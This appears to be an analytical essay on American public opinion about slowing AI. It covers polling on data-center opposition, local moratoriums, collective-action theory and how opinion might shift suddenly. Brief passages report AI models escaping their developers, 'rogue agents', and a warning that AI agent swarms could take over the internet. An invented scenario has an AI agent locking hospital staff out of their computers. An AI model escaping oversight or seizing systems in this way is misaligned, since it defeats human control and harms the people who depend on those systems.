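The measures restricted data center construction but not AI research, so a company that can't build in Ohio may train the same model somewhere else. People who vote for such a restriction are trying to slow AI only if that is one of their reasons, and most of them give other reasons.

Gallup found that 48% of adults strongly opposed a local AI data center and 7% strongly favored one. Total opposition, strong or not, was well above the 53% who opposed a local nuclear power plant. It also exceeded 63%, the highest opposition to nuclear plants that Gallup has recorded since 2001. In April, Gallup asked opponents to give their reasons in their own words. Half mentioned data centers' use of resources, including 18% who named water and 18% who named energy. About one in five mentioned local quality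 of life, such as traffic, and a similar share mentioned costs such as utility bills. Most of the remaining answers concerned AI.

Andy Masley, a blogger who worries about the dangers of AI himself, used these answers to argue that the backlash is mostly about the buildings. Gallup categorized 14% of opponents as expressing negative views of AI and 13% as having specific concerns about it. Gallup didn't publish the overlap between the two groups, so between 14% and 27% of opponents mentioned AI. Since 71% of adults opposed a local data center, between 10% and 19% of all adults both opposed one and mentioned AI when asked why, far fewer than the 64% who say AI is moving too fast.

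Other evidence also suggests that dislike of AI isn't the main cause of opposition to data centers. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports that 54% of people who never used AI expected it to harm the country, compared with 29% of heavy users. Yet 64% of nonusers and 60% of heavy users opposed local data centers. If dislike of AI were the main cause, heavy users should have been much less opposed. Opposition also rose 12 points between Annenberg's two surveys while expectations of AI stayed flat, so changing views of AI can't explain the increase.

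*The American People Really Hate Data Centers*, an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, argues the opposite: people dislike AI, technology companies, big money and new construction, and then settle on water or electricity as a reason. Data centers poll worse than coal plants, which do far more harm to their neighbors. On this view, data centers give people who are uneasy about AI something they can act against, so Gallup's respondents may not know their own motives.

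That last point is fair, because people asked for reasons give whichever ones come to mind, as Zaller and Feldman found. The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* got quite different answers by asking about reasons directly. Close to 80% of opponents said they had considered all five factors on its list, including AI development. But it is easy to say yes to everything on a list. When opponents answered in their own words, the most common were "water", "resources" and "environment".

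Redmond Channel Partner's *Survey Finds AI Skepticism Is Fueling Opposition* (2026) reports that attitudes toward AI and big technology companies predicted opposition to data centers better than living near one did. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because so few people live near a data center that proximity could hardly predict much. In a Milltown poll described in Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026), only 8% of opponents knew of one near their home. Most opponents are presumably worried about one that might be built nearby.

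Another result from Milltown's poll is harder to explain by local motives alone. While 34% would oppose a data center near their home, 49% supported a moratorium on building new ones, so at least 15% of respondents supported a moratorium but would not oppose a data center nearby. Some of them may want AI itself to slow down, but others may only want to settle who pays for the electricity before more are built.

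Sources disagree even about the local reasons for opposing data centers. The magazine *Reason* called electricity prices voters' primary concern, but a Harvard–MIT poll found that effects on a community's quality of life mattered twice as much as prices, according to Axios' *Electricity rates aren't top concern about data centers, poll shows* (2026). In that poll, about 40% favored local data centers and about 32% opposed them, whereas Gallup had found 71% opposed in March. Gallup asked specifically about AI data centers, which may account for part of the difference. Masley noted that AI data centers poll worse than traditional ones.

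A survey could measure how much AI itself matters by describing data centers that differ only in purpose, with the same size, water use, power use and tax payments. One random group of 1,000 people would hear about a proposed center for training new AI models, and another group of 1,000 would hear about one for storing hospital and bank records. The margin of error on the difference would be about 4 points. If 70% opposed the AI center and 65% opposed the other, the November votes would have had little to do with AI. If only 40% opposed the other, AI would account for a large part of the opposition.

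Opposition to data centers seems to have grown because people changed their minds, not because they revealed views they had been hiding, as in Kuran's cascades. Masley cites two polls by Heatmap, a climate news site, that found registered voters evenly split on a nearby data center in August 2025 and 71% opposed by May 2026. People had little reason to hide their views in these polls. The LessWrong essay, however, lists "preference cascades" among the causes of the opposition.

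### Petitions, protests and campaign money

Organizing a ballot measure takes much more effort than voting on one, and it is public. Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* reports that opponents in Wilmington filed 1,529 signatures to challenge the rezoning. They needed 1,122, which was 35% of the number who had voted in the last election for governor. That puts turnout at about 3,200, so there were nearly half as many signatures as voters in that election. No comparable share of any town's voters has signed anything on slowing AI.

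Organizers against data centers in Ohio have been very successful locally but less so statewide. The state had 125 local moratoriums by the election (Rogelberg, 2026, *Ohio already has 125 local data center moratoriums*). *Inside Ohio's Revolt Against Data Centers* (Gearino, 2026) describes a group of activists who helped bring about votes in ten communities and now want a statewide ban. A proposed constitutional amendment to ban data centers missed the 2026 ballot (Henry, 2026, *Ohio Proposed Constitutional Amendment to Ban Data Centers*).

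Similar opinions can also lead to different amounts of action. Researchers at Caltech found similar support for a state ban in Texas and Michigan, but 12 Michigan counties had bans, compared with one in Texas. Texas counties have little power over land use, which may be part of the reason. At least 18 state legislatures have considered bans, and many of the bills are stuck in committee.

Protests show the same contrast between data centers and the pace of AI. Opponents of data centers have held more than a hundred protests at the same time, according to Tom's Hardware's *Polls reveal local utility hikes and noise drive US data center protests*. Protests about AI itself have mostly been small. PauseAI, a group that campaigns for an international pause on the most powerful systems, drew several dozen people to Google DeepMind's London office in June 2025. In October 2026, after a summer of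 alarming news, Fortune ran a photograph of "a small group" holding signs for AI restrictions outside New York's City Hall. One photograph can't establish the size of a movement, but a cause with 64% support might have been expected to draw a larger crowd.

Most of the money came from a few people on the pro-AI side. Leading the Future, a political network backed by Silicon Valley investors and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman, announced about $100 million in backing when it launched in August 2025, Mills reported. The roughly 170 million American adults who think AI is moving too fast could have matched that by giving 60 cents each. Chow (2026) reported in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that pro-AI groups struggled to turn their spending into victories. Those results are only weak evidence of what voters think about AI, because the groups backed candidates of both parties in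 a year when Republicans lost nearly everywhere.

The wave also makes it hard to tell whether campaigning against data centers helped. Democrats who took hard lines on data centers won governorships that Republicans had long held in Texas, Ohio and Georgia, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). But Reason noted that Democrats who led their advertising with the issue tended to do worse than those who didn't, and operatives in both parties told the New York Post that the message was performing poorly. The candidates who stressed data centers may have been in harder races to begin with.

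Of the two governors who had become less supportive of data centers over the summer, Abbott, the Texas Republican, lost and Shapiro, the Pennsylvania Democrat, won. Their parties probably mattered much more than their change of position.

### Why a majority may not organize

Even people who support a slowdown openly and firmly, and think it very important, may do nothing to bring it about. The economist Mancur Olson explained why in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Everyone who wants a slowdown would benefit from it, including those who did nothing, and one person's effort would hardly change the odds. Each supporter therefore does better by leaving the work to others, even though all would be better off if everyone helped.

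As an example with invented numbers, suppose a slowdown is worth $1,000 to each of the 170 million adults who think AI is moving too fast, and an hour of campaigning raises the chance of a slowdown by one in ten million. That hour is worth $17,000 to the whole group but only a hundredth of a cent to the campaigner, who could have spent it earning $20. Because each person gains so little by campaigning, nearly everyone stays home, and the group loses a great deal.

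Olson's explanation differs from the low-priority one because how important the issue is to people barely affects this calculation. If the slowdown were worth $100,000 to each person, the campaigner would still gain only one cent from her hour. Kuran left the benefit of the policy itself out of his 1989 model for the same reason. Supporters in his model are afraid to speak first, while Olson's have nothing to fear but gain too little from acting.

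Olson thought small groups could escape this problem, because each member has a larger share of the benefit and others notice who isn't helping. Wilmington, where one more signature made a visible difference, is close to such a group. The AI industry is too, since a few investors each have enough at stake to pay for a campaign themselves. Olson argued that large groups need something extra, such as compulsory dues or benefits that only members get. A trade union can offer its members legal help, but nobody has yet found an equivalent for people who want AI slowed.

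The theory predicts too little action, though. By the same reasoning, hardly anyone should vote in a national election, yet well over 100 million Americans do. Some people get satisfaction from acting on their beliefs, which Kuran called expressive utility. Olson's problem also affects campaigns on climate change, abortion and guns, which all have large organizations. The problem can therefore explain why most supporters of a slowdown do nothing, but not why they do less than supporters of other causes. Part of the answer may be that those causes have had decades to build organizations and have the support of a political party.

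### No party to carry the issue

Parties solve some of Olson's problem because politicians benefit personally from organizing people when it helps them win office. But a party will do this only if voters associate the issue with it, and voters mostly don't associate AI with either party. In AP-NORC's poll, 39% of adults trusted neither party to handle AI well. In Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026), a progressive poll from early October, 44% trusted neither side on AI or weren't sure, compared with 26% on jobs and the economy and 20% on immigration. Democrats led Trump and the Republicans on AI by 32% to 23%.

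Even among partisans, only about half of Democrats and half of Republicans think their own party is better on AI, and roughly three in ten in each say neither party is, according to the Associated Press story on the AP-NORC poll. Stephanie Stewart, a teacher in Utah who wants the government to regulate AI, told the AP that she wouldn't trust the Democrats more "until I see anything coming from anyone". Voters already trusted neither party to handle AI in March, before the summer's incidents with AI agents, according to a Washington Times (2026) report on an NBC News poll. In that poll, 57% thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits.

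Distrust of both parties could be both a cause and a result of their inaction. Voters have no reason to trust a party that has done little, and that party has little reason to act if the issue wins it no votes. Republicans who want a slowdown are in the hardest position, since their own president opposes it and many of them would not vote for a Democrat over AI. In the local votes on data centers, however, people could vote without having to trust either party.

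A survey could show whether low priority or a lack of organization keeps people from acting on AI. If 3% of voters named AI or data centers as their top issue, as in NBC's October poll, a panel of 10,000 would include about 300 of them. The survey would ask them, and voters who put abortion or health care first, whether they had donated, marched or contacted a legislator about their issue in the past year. If the AI group were as active as the others, low priority would be the main obstacle. If a tenth of the AI group had acted, compared with a third of the abortion group, many people would be ready to act on AI but would have no organization or party to join.

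## How sudden change would look under each explanation

If a large movement to slow AI appeared within a month, many people would conclude that Americans had been hiding their views. Kuran's model encourages that conclusion, because its cascades start only where people have been concealing what they want.

Sudden change can also happen without a chain reaction, because a single event can reach everyone at once. An accident can make millions of people care more about something they already say they want. News or a party leader can change what people want, most easily if they had hardly thought about the subject.

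Speed alone therefore can't identify the cause. The explanations differ in which measurements would move:

| | Hidden support | Low priority | Weak opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support in anonymous surveys | Flat | Flat | Rises or falls |
| Support people voice under their own names | Jumps toward the anonymous figure | Already close to the anonymous figure | Moves with the anonymous figure |
| Share who rank the issue near the top | Little change | Jumps | Little change |
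| Event needed | Can be tiny | Must affect many people directly | Widely heard news, or a cue from a trusted leader |
| Afterward | Tends to last, because speaking has become safer | Fades as other problems return | Can reverse with the next news or cue |

### Three towns and a hospital

Three hypothetical towns have 1,000 adults each, and researchers survey all of them, so there is no sampling error. In the factory town, the main employer makes chips for AI companies, and people expect trouble at work if they criticize AI. In the farming town, people say freely that AI is moving too fast, but a drought worries them far more. In the suburb, most people have barely thought about AI and pick whichever survey answer sounds sensible. Then an AI agent locks the staff of the regional hospital out of their computers for two days.

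The table gives the invented results before the failure, a month after it and a year after it.

| | Factory town | Farming town | Suburb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Want AI slowed (anonymous survey) | 60%, 60%, 60% | 60%, 60%, 60% | 60%, 75%, 62% |
| Say so under their own names | 12%, 50%, 52% | 58%, 58%, 58% | 58%, 73%, 60% |
| Put AI among their top two issues | 30%, 30%, 30% | 4%, 34%, 12% | 4%, 6%, 4% |

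In the factory town, the failure moved one well-liked supervisor to complain in public. A few colleagues joined in, then their friends, until half the town was saying what it had long thought. A retirement speech might have started the same change. In the farming town, nearly every family uses the hospital, so 300 people moved AI up their list of priorities, but most moved it back down when the drought got worse. In the suburb, 150 people changed their answer, and most changed it back after a few months of positive advertising.

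Suppose an online petition to slow AI collected 10 signatures in each town before the failure and 250 in the month after. Signature counts would show the same surge in all three. A pollster who asked only whether people wanted AI slowed would detect a change in the suburb but miss the upheaval in the factory town. To tell the factory town from the farming town, pollsters would need a ranking question or a comparison of named and anonymous answers, and they would have to start asking before the failure. Real countries contain all three kinds of people, so their results will be less distinct.

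### Guns after Uvalde

On May 24, 2022, a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at an elementary school in Uvalde, Texas. In June, 55% of registered voters said that gun policy would be extremely important to their vote for Congress, level with the economy. By October the share had fallen to 38%, according to Gallup's *Economy Is Top Election Issue; Abortion and Crime Next* (2022). No other issue's share changed by a statistically meaningful amount.

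Americans don't hide their views on guns, so hidden support can't explain this change. Weak opinion explains a little of it. Gallup also asked whether gun laws should be stricter, and the share who said yes fell from 66% to 57% over the same months. But the importance rating fell about twice as far, so low priority fits better, though not perfectly.

Gun policy may have become less important to voters because they moved on, or because they got some of what they wanted when Congress passed a gun violence law in June. Among Democrats, who were more likely to want such a law, the share calling gun policy extremely important fell from 65% to 39%. Among Republicans it fell from 54% to 44%. The larger drop among Democrats fits the idea that the law satisfied people, but Democrats may also have reacted more strongly to the shooting, so that their concern fell more as the reaction faded.

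Importance ratings don't measure which policy people favor. In October, slightly more Republicans than Democrats rated gun policy extremely important, and many of those Republicans presumably wanted fewer restrictions. A jump in the importance of AI could likewise mobilize voters who want faster development, particularly if the cause was a Chinese breakthrough rather than an accident.

### Abortion after *Roe*

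In June 2022 the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 ruling that had guaranteed a right to abortion. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), Lakshya Jain, who directs political data at the magazine The Argument, used the reversal to suggest how opinion on AI might move. Jain said that ending *Roe* had been unpopular beforehand, but that polling "didn't really show how bad it would get for Republicans" until it happened, "and then opinion just collapsed".

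If people already opposed ending *Roe*, the ruling only had to make them care enough to punish the party responsible, without changing their view of abortion. That is the low-priority pattern, and Gallup's ratings are consistent with it. In October 2022, 42% of voters called abortion extremely important to their vote, compared with 27% in 2006 and 17% in 2002. These readings are too far apart to show how sudden the change was.

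The change seems to have come before the ruling, or very soon after it, since abortion's rating hardly moved between June and October. A draft of the decision had leaked in early May, and that month Gallup found that a record share of Americans said a candidate must share their views on abortion. People may have reacted to a credible threat before the loss happened.

In Wlezien's terms, a woman who wanted abortion to stay legal had what she wanted until 2022. Then the gap between her preference and the policy widened sharply, though her opinion stayed the same. The rise since 2006 was larger among women (33% to 51%) than among men (21% to 32%).

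People who want AI slowed have never had the slower pace they want, so no court can suddenly take it away, as the Supreme Court did with the constitutional right to abortion in 2022. Mass layoffs would be a closer parallel, since they would take away something people already have. Voters in 2022 also knew which party had wanted *Roe* overturned, but voters today have no such clear target on AI.

The Argument's poll of 3,008 registered voters, taken from May 29 to June 3, 2026, suggests how much the share of voters who prioritize AI could jump. Of those polled, 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, and 6% listed AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all voters were in the first group but not the second. That means only about one in 14 of those who expected extinction made AI a top issue, hardly more than among other voters. If a crisis led half of that quarter to put AI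 in their top two, the share doing so would rise from 6% to about 18%. But some of them may have been guessing about extinction and might not make AI a priority even in a crisis.

The same poll suggests that personal exposure to AI may change people's opinions as well as their priorities. Voters opposed a ban on automation in most industries, but they did not oppose one in software engineering or manufacturing, which Jain and his colleagues described as the two most exposed to AI. Asked what would raise the issue's importance, Jain's colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worried that it would be a crisis.

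### What moved in September 2026

The autumn of 2026 was close to a natural test. It followed the AI break-ins disclosed in July, which the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* recounts. *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (Veiga, 2026) reports that four days after Coxon resigned on September 8, Dario Amodei called for a slower pace and warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year.

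*Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that public attention to AI risk had "surged" in the days after Coxon's post. This newsletter comes from a group that campaigns on AI risk, but the post's 100 million views also suggest a sharp rise in attention. Hindustan Times' *America's great AI freakout has begun* (2026) described worries growing intense in offices and around dinner tables.

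Search data would be a useful check, but published figures for September 2026 are hard to find, and an earlier unexplained rise is a reason to read such data cautiously. The LessWrong post *why did interest in ai risk and ai safety spike in june* describes Google searches for "AI risk" and "AI safety" that climbed sharply on June 5, 2025, stayed high for eight weeks and dropped back on August 2. Nobody in the discussion offered a convincing explanation. One reader suggested a European Commission consultation, but it opened a day after the rise began and didn't last the same length of time. A jump in searches in September 2026 would be easier to explain, but it would still show curiosity rather than what people wanted or how much they cared.

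Support for slowing AI did not jump. The share of people who thought AI was moving too fast was about the same in late September as before the summer. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed since March. Even after months of news about rogue agents, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about agents doing so on their own.

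Worry did rise a little. International Business Times' *Americans Are Growing More Worried About AI* (2026) reported a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 39% said AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36% a month earlier and the highest share since the question was first asked in March. With samples of about a thousand, chance alone could produce a difference of that size. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported growing worry in Britain after the same warnings.

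SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) argued that belief in the danger "rose on cue" while behavior stayed the same. It cited a POLITICO poll of 2,064 adults from September 13 to 15, in which 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would someday destroy humanity, 48% favored a pause and 31% favored carrying on. A year earlier, 53% told YouGov that AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity. But people can see a moderate risk without thinking the outcome likely, so the two figures don't establish a rise. The blog's main evidence on behavior is a London march of about 300 people, which took place in February and so isn't evidence of how anyone responded in September.

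The importance people gave AI barely changed either. Technology stayed at 1% in Gallup's open question in August and September. Gallup often interviews early in the month, so part of the September sample may have answered before the story spread, but later readings were also low. At the end of October, Saad reported that the economy, health care and the Iran war led voters' priorities. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) described an AP-NORC survey in which living costs ranked well ahead of AI.

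For the general public, September resembles the farming town if the hospital had only warned that its computers might fail. People already wanted AI slowed. They heard more about the reasons, but their priorities stayed the same. Uvalde had victims, whereas Coxon and Amodei were describing something that might happen. Personal stakes may be growing more slowly. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) found that 27% of workers feared technology could make their job obsolete, up seven points in a year.

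If many people had been hiding their support for slowing AI, a wave of them should have declared it once the chief executives of the leading companies publicly agreed that AI should slow down. That agreement made the opinion about as respectable as it could be, but no such wave followed. Hidden support could still be large without a wave if people's thresholds for speaking out are badly spaced, or if the penalties come from somewhere else, such as a local party.

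Among industry leaders, the pattern looks more like a cascade. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis each publicly endorsed Amodei's argument soon after he made it, according to SmarterArticles. Nobody had surveyed them anonymously beforehand, so they may have already held this view privately or only just adopted it. Anthropic and OpenAI had both called in June for ways to slow down, so there was less hidden support left to reveal.

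The flat total does not rule out weak opinion. The two parties seem to have moved in opposite directions over the summer, so the effects of alarming news and party cues may have canceled out. Longer trends show a similar divide. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* found that concern about AI ending humanity rose from 42% to 61% among liberals between 2023 and September 2026, while among conservatives it went from 45% to 44%. The change among liberals took three years, though, and it may reflect what they learned about AI as well as whom they trust.

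### What a forecaster should measure

A forecaster who suspects hidden support should compare people's named and anonymous answers, and ask them how many others would have to speak out before they did. Both measures together would show only that a cascade was possible. Once one starts, there is little time to react. The Berlin Wall opened about two months after East Germany's first large marches.

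If support is sincere but low-priority, change would show up in polls that rank issues, such as Gallup's open question or the share who put AI in their top two issues. Gradual change would come with months of warning, because inflation has to ease or layoffs have to spread before AI climbs the list. An accident would come without warning, but its effects are easier to predict because polls already show how many people agree with a slowdown and how few make it a priority. The response to the Uvalde shooting suggests that AI's jump in the rankings would appear within weeks and that much of it could fade within four months. An AI disaster in March might therefore affect a November election less than a smaller one in October.

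Congress can act within that window if a bill is ready. It passed the 2022 gun law about a month after the Uvalde shooting. For AI, a forecaster should check which proposals legislators could take up quickly, and whether any would slow development or only compensate people for its effects.

If opinion is weak, tracking sudden change requires repeated interviews with the same people and separate figures for each party. The earliest sign would usually be a leader changing position, followed within weeks or months by that leader's supporters. Support could fall as easily as rise, so a forecaster shouldn't assume it will stay at 64% or higher.

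Rough probabilities help compare these routes. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that the public conceals enough support for a large cascade and, if it does, a 5% chance that something sets one off in a given year. The chance of a cascade that year is then 0.5%. Suppose the same forecaster sees a 20% chance that year of an AI accident serious enough to dominate the news for weeks, and a 50% chance that such an accident would make AI a leading issue. The chance of a sudden change by that route is then 10%. These inputs are guesses, but their combined error would have to exceed a factor of 20 for a cascade to be the more likely source of a sudden change.

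One monthly survey could follow all three routes. It would ask 2,000 adults whether AI is moving too fast and which two issues matter most to them, and it would attach names to a random half of the answers. A month-to-month change of about 3 points in the "too fast" share would stand out from chance. Because so few people rank AI among their top issues, a smaller rise in that share, from 5% to 7%, would stand out too. Asking every month would matter more than asking many questions, since a pollster who starts after an accident has no earlier answers for comparison.
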